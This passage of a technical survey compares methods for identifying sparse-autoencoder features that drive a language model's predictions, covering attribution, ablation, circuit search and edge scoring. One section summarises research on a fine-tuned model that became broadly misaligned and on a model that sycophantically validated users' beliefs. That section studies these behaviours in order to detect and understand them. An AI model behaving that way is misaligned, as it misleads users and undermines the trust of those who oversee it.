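This matters in practice because internal states have many dimensions. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and no group had more than eleven prompts. The differences within such a group span at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical edit lay outside those dimensions. More prompts would cover more directions, and stronger assumptions about F could narrow the range of possible effects. Researchers with access to the model don't need either, because the gradient measures how the output responds in the unobserved directions.

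The proof also covers raw activation, since we can observe it. But the experiments tested only scores that measure how a feature varies with the answer, so they are evidence about correlation-type methods rather than about picking the most active features.

### Predicting the effect of an ablation

Guo and colleagues ran these experiments on the same four models and SAEs as in their attribution test, described earlier. The eleven tasks included capitals, birthplaces, antonyms, arithmetic and indirect object identification.

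One way to predict the effect of an ablation from observations alone is to fit a linear probe, which regresses the answer's log-probability on the strength of the feature's direction at the last token. The predicted effect is the slope multiplied by how much the ablation changes that strength.

The probe predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 91% to 97% for attribution. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change when the feature is inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. This rule could account for most of the gap between 17% and 50%, so the figures make correlations look more misleading than they are.

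A fairer version averages the feature over all the tokens of the prompt. This almost eliminated the predictions of zero, but the direction of the effect predicted by the probe still differed from the one given by attribution for 16% to 54% of features, depending on the model and the type of average. The probe also usually predicted effects several times too large.

Guo and colleagues split the gap between the probe and attribution into three parts:

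probe prediction − attribution = R + O − C

- R is the error from using a slope fitted across prompts in place of the model's average sensitivity on each prompt. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the internal state.
- O is the error from a mismatch between what the ablation changes and what usually rises and falls with the probe's reading. For example, other features may vary with this one although the ablation leaves them alone, and the ablation may remove the feature at tokens the probe doesn't read.
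- C is the covariance between the size of the edit and the sensitivity across prompts. It arises because an ablation removes more from some prompts than from others.

R and O made up 89% to 98% of the combined size of the three parts. When Guo and colleagues set features to zero, the largest share in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models came from the part of O at tokens the probe doesn't read.

### Choosing features to intervene on

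A method that predicts effects badly could still choose good features. To test this, Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to ten features per task on one set of prompts, then set those features to zero on other prompts. The table shows the average size of the effect on the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations. For methods other than attribution, the values are attribution's score minus the reported difference.

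| Features chosen by | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Difference between high and low outputs | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Probe slope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | less than 0.01 |

FDFI is a statistical measure of feature importance that accounts for correlations between features. The third row compares a feature's average activation on prompts where the answer had a high log-probability with its average on prompts where the log-probability was low.

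Attribution beat correlation, the rank test and the probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. It also beat FDFI in 23 of the 28, but in Gemma-2-2B the FDFI features had a clearly larger effect on average. When Guo and colleagues allowed for variation between tasks, attribution's overall advantage over FDFI was no longer statistically significant. A good observational method can therefore compete with attribution, at least on some models.

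The comparison also favours attribution because Guo and colleagues chose the attribution set to maximise the sum of its estimated effects, so its features mostly push the answer in the same direction. The other methods ignored direction, so the effects of their features could cancel when the features were ablated together. Comparing the features one at a time would have avoided this.

They did make one such comparison, using steering instead of ablation. For each combination of model and task, they checked which method gave first place to the feature with the largest effect on the output per unit of change. The candidates were features FDFI had already selected.

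| Size of the change | Attribution | FDFI | Probe slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 of 28 | 4 | 2 |
| The feature's maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 times the maximum | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Random choice would be right about 3.3 times out of 28, so FDFI and the probe were no better than chance for changes of any size. Attribution was perfect for small changes, as expected, because it measures the slope on the same prompts. Its advantage mostly disappeared at five times the maximum activation, where the slope no longer describes what the model does.

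The paper comes closest to comparing features by activation size in the Turkish example described earlier. FDFI ranked the feature with the larger edit first, though it had almost no effect, and ranked the more influential feature 23rd out of 39. In this one case, choosing the feature that contributed most to the internal state would have led to the same mistake.

### Differences in activation

Researchers who want to explain a behaviour often look for features that are more active when it occurs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared this approach with attribution in two case studies at OpenAI. In the first, OpenAI had fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate health information, and it had become misaligned more broadly. In the second, a model sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

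The attribution ranking used the paired completions described earlier, all from the misaligned model, with 35 pairs in the first study and 148 in the second. It selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. The activation ranking selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one.

To test both lists, the researchers suppressed each feature in the misaligned model or added it to the well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the results. In both studies, more features on the attribution list changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both studies. It responds to emotionally charged political writing. When added to the well-behaved model, it had the strongest effect of any feature on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and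 undesirable validation by 40%.

This supports attribution, but the two lists differ in what is compared as well as in the score. The attribution list comes from comparing two completions from one model, and the activation list comes from comparing two models. Fine-tuning can change many features unrelated to the bad behaviour, and these would appear only on the activation list. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to work even less well after broader fine-tuning, for the same reason.

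There is no simple way to remove this difference. They calculated attribution over the tokens of the prompt, which both completions share. The activations on those tokens are the same for both, since a language model processes the prompt before it writes anything. For each feature and token, the score is therefore

attribution difference = (difference in sensitivity) × (strength of the feature's direction − its average strength)

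Within one model, the difference in activation over the same tokens would be zero for every feature. A comparison would have required the tokens of the completions, where a feature may be active because of the bad text the model has already written.

Steering is also an imperfect test of what caused the original completions, because adding a feature to a well-behaved model shows only what the feature can do. Suppressing the feature in the misaligned model is closer to an ablation, and attribution did better on that test too.

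Activation differences can also mostly reflect wording, so a feature that seems to represent reasoning may only be responding to words like "wait" or "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest standardised difference. Inserting a few of each feature's most activating words into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of these features, depending on the combination.

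Ma and colleagues suggest that SAE training makes this more likely. In their simplified model, reasoning text produces a fixed component of the internal state, such as a signal for the word "wait", and another component that varies with the content. The varying component has strength b and is spread over n directions. The model's sparsity penalty λ reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets the small ones to zero.

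For example, if λ is half of b, a constant component of strength b shrinks only to 0.75b. If the varying part is spread over 100 directions, a typical coefficient is about 0.1b, which is less than the 0.25b that the penalty removes. Ma and colleagues' formula implies that the features then keep at most 1.4% of the varying part's squared length. With 16 directions, the limit would be 48%. This calculation for an idealised SAE explains how the problem could arise, but doesn't show that the penalty causes it in real SAEs.

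The insertion test measures what activates a feature, not the feature's effect on the output, so a feature for "wait" could still cause the model to write "wait" next. But the test does undermine the claim that the feature represents reasoning. In a small experiment, steering these features also changed results little on the benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used.

### Total change in the output

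The best evidence for ranking by activation comes from Picozzi, who ablated 57 SAE features in layer 12 of Pythia-410M, across 303 combinations of feature and context. For each combination, Picozzi measured the KL divergence between the original and ablated predictions, which captures the change across the whole vocabulary. The rank correlation between the KL divergence and the feature's activation was 0.896, so ablating more active features usually changed the output more.

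This doesn't contradict the results above, because the output measure is different. Setting feature i to zero changes the internal state by −fᵢvᵢ. Using the approximations from the previous section, with G as the matrix of output sensitivity and g as the gradient of the output measure m, the two effects are

KL divergence ≈ ½ fᵢ² (vᵢᵀGvᵢ)

effect on m ≈ fᵢ (g · vᵢ)

The activation is squared in the first formula, which gives it more influence on the ranking. The other factor, vᵢᵀGvᵢ, can't be negative, and is near zero only if the feature's direction affects almost no token's probability. In the second formula, g · vᵢ can be positive, negative or zero. It is zero even for a feature that greatly changes the prediction, if the feature doesn't change the comparison we care about.

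Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 40%, "Rome" 10%, and "the" and "a" 25% each. One feature adds 2 to the logit of "the", and another adds 1 to the logit of "Paris".

| Feature removed | KL divergence | Effect on the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to "the" | 0.26 | 0 |
| Adds 1 to "Paris" | 0.11 | 1 |

The first feature changes the output more than twice as much, but it has nothing to do with why the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome". If it is also more active, activation ranking will put it first.

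On the same 303 ablations, attribution had a rank correlation of 0.987 with the size of the effect on the chosen objective. The 0.896 for activation is a correlation with the total change, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much better attribution is. The 0.896 also pools all of the contexts, and activation may be worse at ranking the features within a single one. The KL approximation above, which includes the sensitivity, predicted the total change better than activation did, with a correlation of 0.997.

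Attribution is also a weak guide to how specifically a feature affects the selected token. Picozzi measured the share of the change in probability that fell on that token, and attribution's correlation with this share was only 0.506. A feature can have a large effect on the answer while changing many other predictions just as much. The squared effect on the objective, divided by the estimated KL divergence, predicted the share much better, with a correlation of 0.935, but predicted the size of the effect poorly, with a correlation of 0.525.

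### When activation ranking is enough

Ranking features by activation is the natural way to check whether an SAE has a feature for a concept. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", Templeton and colleagues found that the five most active features were for the Golden Gate Bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. They also checked which concepts their SAEs covered by inspecting the five most active features on the last token of a phrase. The largest SAE had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the language model could list them all.

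Even for this purpose, the raw ranking often needs filtering. Templeton and colleagues found that the most active features on a prompt were often about syntax, punctuation or particular words. They got better results by keeping only features active on every prompt in a set about the concept, and removing those also active on unrelated prompts. Some features were active on almost any image. After they removed those active on a photograph of Taylor Swift, the top feature for a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge was the one for the bridge.

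Searching by activation can also find features that affect behaviour, but a separate experiment is needed to confirm the effect. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for insecure code by looking for features whose activations separated secure code from vulnerable code. When they set it to five times its maximum activation, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow. This shows that the feature can cause insecure code, but not that it does so when the model writes a vulnerable program on its own.

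Ranking by activation can safely rule out inactive features if ablation sets activations to zero, because ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing. This reduces the candidates from millions to a few hundred per token.

Removing weakly active features is riskier. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, removing all the least active features did almost no harm, but the experiment covered only one layer of one model. In the five-feature model, the least active feature, B, has the largest effect.

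Picozzi's result suggests that ranking by activation is a reasonable way to find the features that disturb the output most, when any change in the prediction counts. This might be useful for checking which parts of an SAE matter to the model at all. For a specific prediction, adding one backward pass gives a much better answer, so there is little reason to rely on activation when gradients are available.

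When gradients aren't available, a researcher could ablate only the most active features and rank those by their measured effects. The result then depends on how many features are tested. On the Bryant prompt, testing the 50 most active features would have missed the features for the Lakers, California and Los Angeles. Testing 100 would have found the Lakers and California features, but finding the Los Angeles feature would have taken at least 162 ablations.

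## Building the set and what it costs

After scoring the features, the researcher still has to decide which ones to keep to explain the prediction. Features that look useless one at a time can matter together, but testing every feature takes a lot of compute, and testing every combination is impossible.

### Counting the runs

Ablation takes one forward pass for each active feature at each token position, plus one for the original run. If a prompt has 20 positions with 100 active features at each, ablating them one at a time at a single layer takes 2,000 forward passes. With SAEs at 30 layers, it takes 60,000.

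Attribution takes two or three passes regardless of the number of features. Integrated gradients repeats the calculation at every step, and Marks and colleagues note that features can share those passes only if none depends on another. Later layers depend on earlier ones, so each layer needs its own set of passes, and the total number of passes grows with the number of steps times the number of layers.

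| Method | One layer | Thirty layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate every active feature | 2,000 forward | 60,000 forward |
| Attribution, replacement value zero | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution, paired prompt | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | about 10 of each | about 300 of each |
| Attribution, then ablate the best 100 | about 100 forward, 1 backward | about 100 forward, 1 backward |

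A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so attribution takes about as much as three or four ablations. The table somewhat overstates the computation ablation needs, since a researcher can batch many ablations and rerun only the layers after the edit. Even with these savings, ablation takes far more computation than attribution.

All of this compute is also multiplied by the number of prompts. With 300 prompts, exhaustive ablation at one layer takes 600,000 runs. Training the SAEs takes separate compute, but only once.

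### Filtering first, ablating second

The last row of the table shows a common compromise, which is to score every feature by attribution, keep the top 100, and ablate each of those to get exact effects. Arora and colleagues similarly keep only the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions before they estimate how neurons affect one another. This leaves up to 500,000 pairs to score.

The ablations can correct a score that was too high, but they can't recover a feature that the filter has already rejected. The filter is most likely to miss features that have a real effect but a slope near zero, such as a feature that saturates an attention head. In some models it may also miss features in early layers, which is why Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients for their main experiments.

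In the five-feature model, the attributions are 1 for A, 4 for B, and zero for C, D and E. A filter that keeps two features therefore keeps A and B. Ablating each of them gives exactly the same score as attribution did, so nothing in the results shows that the three rejected features supply half of the output.

Ablating all the rejected features together would reveal this. The output drops from 10 to 5, whereas it would stay near 10 if the filter had lost nothing important. The check needs only one extra run, so it can be done every time. It can still miss a loss if some rejected features support the answer and others oppose it by the same amount.

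Filtering with integrated gradients would keep C, D and E, but the ablation stage could then discard C and D because removing either one alone has no effect. So an exact score for each feature is not enough to choose a good set.

### Cutting the ranked list

The simplest ways to build a set are to keep the k highest-scoring features or to keep every feature scoring above a threshold. Keeping the top k gives sets of equal size, which makes methods easier to compare. A threshold lets the size vary from prompt to prompt.

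Marks and colleagues average each feature's estimated effect over the prompts and keep the feature if the absolute value of that average exceeds a threshold. They vary the threshold and plot faithfulness against the size of the set, so they don't have to justify a single threshold.

A threshold does little to limit how much the discarded features contribute in total. A thousand features that each supply 0.1% of the output would all fall below a 0.5% threshold, but together they could supply the whole output.

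Scores from different layers also overlap. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues kept neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. This left 257 neurons, so their scores must add up to at least 128% of that sum. One reason is that when an early neuron acts through a later one, both get credit for the same contribution. Total-effect scores from different layers therefore can't be read as shares of the output, even when scores within one layer can.

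Suppose a feature adds 1 to the output measure on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest. Its average effect over the prompts is zero, so Marks and colleagues' rule drops it. Averaging the absolute values would keep it, but small random effects would no longer cancel, so unimportant features would score higher too.

**Combining positions.** Suppose one feature has an effect of 0.1 at each of 20 positions, and another has an effect of 1.5 at a single position. Summing over positions ranks the first feature higher (2.0 to 1.5), while taking each feature's largest effect ranks the second higher (1.5 to 0.1). Summing is better for measuring how much a feature matters to the prediction overall, and the largest effect is more useful for finding a single step in the computation.

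A set built from many prompts may combine mechanisms that the model uses separately. Marks and colleagues automatically sorted a large body of text into groups that each seemed to involve one behaviour, and built a set of features for each group. In one group, Pythia-70M continued numbered sequences such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3". The set for that group included some features for continuing sequences in general and others that recognised one particular repeated pattern. In another group, which had seemed to use a single mechanism, the model predicted "to" in two distinct ways. To explain one prediction, a researcher has to score the features on that prompt.

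### Features that oppose the answer

A feature's effect can be negative, and how a researcher treats negative effects can change which features are in the set. Suppose the empty set scores 0 on the output measure, feature X adds 6, Y adds 3, and Z subtracts 4. The full model then scores 5.

| Features kept | Output | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 1.2 |
| X and Y, the two highest effects | 9 | 1.8 |
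| X and Z, the two largest absolute effects | 2 | 0.4 |
| X, Y and Z | 5 | 1 |

Ranking features by signed effect finds those that pushed the model towards its answer. Ranking by absolute effect also finds those that pushed against that answer, which are needed to explain why the model wasn't more confident. Arora and colleagues kept only positive scores on the Dallas prompt, while Marks and colleagues kept large effects in either direction.

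Opposing features can also make a larger set less faithful than a smaller one. Adding Z to X lowers faithfulness from 1.2 to 0.4, even though Z is part of the computation. A researcher who adds features only when they raise faithfulness will leave Z out.

### Searching for features that work together

A ranking scores each feature once, while greedy search measures the candidates again after each choice, so it can account for the features already in the set. Greedy search starts with every feature ablated, restores the one that raises the output most, and repeats.

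In the five-feature model, greedy search picks B first, which brings the output to 4. Restoring C or D would then add 3, more than E or A would, so the search picks one of them. If it picks C, D then adds nothing, and it picks E next. The table compares the resulting set with sets chosen using the scores from earlier sections.

| How the features are chosen | First three | Output kept, of 10 | Fourth | Output kept |
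|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | B, E, A | 7 | C or D | 10 |
| Effect of restoring one feature | B, C, D | 7 | E | 9 |
| Integrated gradients, all together | B, E, C | 9 | D | 9 |
| Greedy search | B, C, E | 9 | A | 10 |

The rankings differ mainly in how they score C and D, which can replace each other. With four features, greedy search appears to beat integrated gradients 10 to 9, but its set is less complete because it leaves out D.

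Greedy search can also fail when two features work only in combination. In the earlier variant, where C and D contribute C × D / 3, greedy search picks B, E and A, then has to add C or D as the fourth feature with no gain. It ends with 7 points, while B, C, D and E would have kept 9.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial sets at each step. In this example, a beam of three sets is enough to find B, C, D and E. Greedy search already takes 955 runs per prompt to choose 10 features from 100 candidates, and a beam of three takes nearly three times as many.

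In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used beam search to find the neurons behind a prediction in a five-layer model trained on children's stories. They built the model so that at most eight MLP neurons per layer are active at each token, which makes it practical to ablate every active neuron. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. A set of 11 neurons kept 95% of that probability, and removing the set left about 20% of it. Of the searches on 15 other prompts, 14 reached 95% within 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

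These sets are very small, partly because of how Korznikov and colleagues measured them. They ablated only MLP neurons, so the attention layers kept running and could still contribute to the prediction. They also measured the loss in probability, which makes a fall from 98% to 93% look small even though it removes about a third of the log-odds in favour of "eat".

### Pruning, and why the smallest set is out of reach

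A search can also start from the whole model and remove parts. The best-known method is ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues published in 2023. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them. ACDC works backwards from the output, removing one connection at a time. It restores a connection only if removing it changes the model's predictions by at least a set threshold, usually measured in KL divergence.

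The order of removal can affect the result. In the original five-feature model, suppose we remove a feature whenever doing so leaves at least 7 points. If we try A, E, C, D and B in that order, we remove the first three and end with B and D. If we try C and D first, we remove both and end with A, B and E. Both sets keep exactly 7 points, but they share only B, and the second set is larger than it needs to be.

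Whether A, B and E count as minimal depends on the definition. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four definitions, each stricter than the one before. In the table, a set "fails" if it no longer meets the researcher's chosen test of faithfulness.

| Standard | Requirement | Tests for 2,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular member makes the set fail | About 11 |
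| Locally minimal | Removing any single member makes it fail | Up to about 2 million |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of members makes it fail | No efficient method in general |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller set passes | No efficient method in general |

The weakest standard takes so few tests because a binary search can find a set that meets it. The researcher lists the features in any order and looks for a point where adding one more turns a failing set into a passing one. The set needs that last feature, but all the earlier ones could be unnecessary. The usual top-k cut gives no stronger guarantee.

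Pruning until no single feature can be removed gives a locally minimal set, but that set can still contain a group of features that could be removed together. Hadad and colleagues give a logical circuit in which two components cancel each other. Removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working. The same thing can happen in a language model if one feature adds 3 to the output measure and another subtracts 3.

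This problem can't arise if adding features never makes a passing set fail, because then whenever a group can be removed, so can any single member of it. One pass through the candidates is then enough, and it takes 2,000 tests. But opposing features break that condition. Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on image models, using formal proofs that a set stays faithful over a whole range of inputs, so their results don't show how often these cases occur in language models.

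A, B and E meet every standard except the last. A researcher may have to test a huge number of combinations to find the smallest set. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features from 100, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 550 years.

Interactions between features make the smallest set hard to find. If every feature contributed separately, sorting them by effect would find it immediately, however many combinations there were. But suppose a model's output is a sum of capped terms, like the one shared by C and D, and each feature appears in several terms. Keeping the full output then requires at least one feature from every term. Finding the smallest set that does this is the hitting set problem from computer science, which no known algorithm solves efficiently in every case.

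Greedy search can also miss the smallest set of features that covers every term. Suppose there are six terms. Feature P appears in terms 1, 2 and 3, Q in 4, 5 and 6, and R in 1, 2, 4 and 5. Greedy search picks R first because it covers the most terms, then has to add P for term 3 and Q for term 6. P and Q alone cover all six terms.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) formally studies how hard it is to find circuits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites it for the conclusion that finding a minimal circuit is intractable, and gives this as the reason researchers use approximations. Intractability concerns the worst case, so the smallest set for a particular prediction may be easy to find. But a researcher usually can't confirm that a set is the smallest, and several different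 sets may be equally good.

### Learned masks

Another approach turns the choice into an optimisation problem. Each feature gets a gate zᵢ between 0 and 1, which mixes its actual activation with the replacement value:

activation used = zᵢfᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)r

Gradient descent then adjusts all the gates at once to minimise

(difference between the masked and intact outputs) + λ Σ zᵢ

The penalty λ sets how much keeping a feature adds to the loss. Features whose gates stay open form the set. Because the method adjusts the gates together, it can find combinations that scoring features individually misses.

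In the five-feature model with a replacement value of zero and λ = 2, the gate for A closes because A adds only 1 point, and the gate for B opens fully. The gate for E stops at 0.5, because half of E's activation is enough to reach the ceiling of its term. The gates for C and D must add up to 1, but any split works equally well. If both stop at 0.5, the researcher has to decide whether to keep both or neither. Methods of this kind therefore usually push the gates towards 0 or 1 during training.

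Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) used learned masks to prune connections in CodeLlama-13B. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, note that every training step needs a backward pass and that a mask over connections needs one gate per connection. With 16,000 features at each of two layers, that makes 256 million gates. The optimisation may also settle on a mask that isn't the best one. But masks optimise faithfulness directly, which Yin and colleagues acknowledge their own method does not.

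### Sparse regression

In that method, CircuitLasso, Yin and colleagues record activations on many prompts without intervening on the model, then fit a linear regression that predicts the output from the features at one layer. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are the candidates. The same procedure can predict one layer's features from those of an earlier layer. The method needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward pass through the model.

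To explain one prompt, Yin and colleagues multiply each feature's coefficient by its activation on that prompt. This resembles attribution, but uses a slope fitted across prompts instead of the gradient.

The method was fast and fairly accurate on InterpBench, a benchmark of small transformers whose designers know the correct connections. Over 17 tasks, it averaged 3.16 errors in 16.3 seconds, compared with 2.98 errors in 49.1 seconds for EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients to connections. These tests used the models' own components, not SAE features.

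Yin and colleagues then compared CircuitLasso with SHIFT, a procedure Marks and colleagues developed for SAE features. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They found the features that influenced its decisions and ablated those that a person judged irrelevant to the profession. With Pythia-70M, this raised the accuracy for profession on a balanced test set from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of outputs that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing.

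CircuitLasso gave slightly better accuracy, 90.5%, and found the features in 36.5 seconds, compared with 257.6 for SHIFT. On Gemma-2-9B, the times were 107 and 908 seconds. The comparison is uneven, though, because CircuitLasso searched only one layer here, while SHIFT covers the whole model. The task also suits a correlational method because the aim is to remove features that carry information about gender, whether or not they affect the classifier.

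The objection from Guo and colleagues' proof still applies to a specific prediction, because observations alone can't determine the effect of an ablation. Suppose features A and B contribute 0.1A + 2B to the output, and A is always five times as active as B across the prompts. Their contribution then equals both 0.5A and 2.5B. A regression that penalises large coefficients will keep A and drop B, although B supplies four fifths of the contribution. Rescaling the features would remove the bias toward A but wouldn't show which feature contributes more.

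Yin and colleagues found a likely case of this in GPT-2 small, where a feature for hunger and thirst helped to predict a feature for words like "himself" one layer later. They suspect the two features merely occur in the same sentences. They also warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects. The regression can be a way to propose candidates with little compute, but they need to be tested by ablation before anyone calls them causes.

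### Subject-verb agreement in SAE features

Marks and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that a small set of SAE features can account for a behaviour. They studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B choose between singular and plural verbs in four kinds of sentence, with prompts ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". They paired each prompt with one that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

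They scored features and error terms by integrated gradients, kept those above a threshold, and replaced everything else with its average at the same token position. They measured faithfulness on new sentences, and repeated the procedure with neurons instead of features.

| Model | Features and error terms for most of the performance | Neurons for half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 or fewer | about 1,500 |
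| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

Removal showed a similar difference. Eliminating the models' performance took only a few features, but hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The numbers in the middle column exclude the model's early layers. Early features often respond to particular words, and the new sentences contained different words, so Marks and colleagues did not test the first third of the set. In Pythia, they measured faithfulness from layer 2 onwards. The sets therefore show how the later layers use information about the subject, but not how the model first extracts it from the words. The counts also include SAE error terms, so they aren't directly comparable with the neuron counts.

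To see whether a person could understand such a set, they raised the threshold to 0.1 for sentences with a relative clause, such as "The girl that the teacher sees". This left 86 features and error terms in Pythia. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. Others detect where the clause begins and ends, which lets the model carry the subject's number past "teacher" to the verb. Gemma's set, with 223 members, also had features that track whether the current noun phrase is singular or plural.

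Both explanations are plausible, but each set had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the part of the mechanism that Marks and colleagues examined in detail accounts for about a fifth of the performance. The count of 86 members is consistent with the figure of about 100 for most of the performance, because that figure is an average over four kinds of sentence, and agreement across a clause probably takes more steps than the simplest kind. Still, a set small enough to read may be quite different from one large enough to explain most of the behaviour.

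### The same task in neurons

Arora and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but used neurons from inside the MLP instead of the coordinates of the layers' outputs, and RelP instead of integrated gradients. They concluded that neurons can give sets as small as SAE features do.

The choice of neuron mattered more, making the sets about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues think it helps because the nonlinearity encourages the model to store distinct information in each of these neurons. After this change, neurons still needed somewhat larger sets than SAE features, but RelP closed the gap. The resulting sets have about 200 neurons, compared with roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position.

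Arora and colleagues also scored neurons without paired prompts, using only the original sentences and a replacement value of zero. The sets were still much smaller with neurons from inside the MLP than with the other kinds of neuron. RelP also takes less computation than integrated gradients, and using neurons avoids training an SAE and holding it in memory.

This removes most of the evidence from the earlier comparison that SAEs give smaller sets than neurons. The gap between 100 features and 1,500 neurons in Pythia partly reflects a poor choice of neuron. Arora and colleagues used a different model and different SAEs, but they report that further tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B support the same conclusion. Their sets contain only MLP neurons, and the set-up suggests that the attention layers run as usual during the test. If so, 200 neurons are enough only in combination with the attention layers.

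SAE features may still be easier to understand. Marks and colleagues recruited people who rated SAE features as much more interpretable than neurons, although the neurons were again the coordinates of layer outputs. On the Dallas prompt, Arora and colleagues selected 23 of the 257 neurons by hand for their especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top prediction, but changing those of the "state" group did not. They concede that a reasonably complete set still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

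## Tracing effects between features across layers

Scores from different layers can overlap, as they did on the Dallas prompt, because an early feature and the later one it acts through are both scored for the same contribution. If two features in different layers each have an ablation effect of 3, the scores alone don't show whether they contribute 3 points each or share the same 3. Researchers tell these cases apart by scoring edges, which are the effects of one feature on another.

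### How to score an edge

An invented model has three features in successive layers, U, V and W, where V = 2U and W = U + V, and its output is m = W/2. If U is 2 on some prompt, then V is 4, W is 6 and m is 3. Setting U to zero lowers m by 3, setting V to zero lowers it by 2, and setting W to zero lowers it by 3. These effects sum to 8, although the output is 3.

Marks and colleagues score the edge from an earlier feature i to a later feature j as a product of three factors. With the sign chosen so that a supporting edge scores positive, the formula is

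edge from i to j = (∂m/∂fⱼ) × [∂fⱼ/∂fᵢ − Σₖ (∂fⱼ/∂fₖ)(∂fₖ/∂fᵢ)] × (fᵢ − r)

The first factor is the later feature's sensitivity and the last is the earlier feature's change in activation, both defined as in ordinary attribution. The factor in square brackets is the later feature's direct response to the earlier one, which is the full gradient minus the contribution of every path through an intermediate feature k.

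For example, if raising U by 1 raises W by 3, and 2 of that increase comes through V, then the direct effect of U on W is 3 − 2 = 1.

| Edge | Sensitivity of m to the later feature | Direct response | Change in the earlier feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U to V | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| V to W | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| U to W | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

W's effect of 3 therefore consists of 1 point that comes directly from U and 2 points that come from U through V. The effects of all three features are drawn from the same 3 points.

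The score estimates the effect of setting the later feature to the value it would have if the earlier one were ablated, while leaving the earlier feature's other routes to the output unchanged.

The subtraction needs care when the intermediate features affect one another. Marks and colleagues apply it to edges from one layer's residual stream to the next, where the intermediate routes run through attention and the MLP. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so neither feeds the other. In models such as GPT-2, attention feeds the MLP, so subtracting full gradients would remove the route through both twice.

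Arora and colleagues score edges between neurons. They calculate the share of the later neuron's activation that comes from the earlier one, and multiply it by the later neuron's attribution. With a replacement value of zero, this score equals the product above, computed with RelP's gradients. To get direct effects, they block the gradient at the MLPs in between, so they don't need the subtraction.

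In a test on subject-verb agreement, sets of edges chosen by direct effect reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, and did better than sets chosen by total effect or by integrated gradients. This supports removing the indirect routes when measuring an edge's effect, but a graph with 100,000 edges is still too large for a person to read.

### The replacement model

An edge between SAE features in different layers usually passes through an MLP, so its gradient is only an approximation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this by replacing the MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features add to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones:

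MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ sum of (activation × direction for layer ℓ) over all features at layers up to ℓ

The largest of these transcoders for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. On an average token, 88 of them were active, and the reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token and a reconstruction error of about 21.7%.

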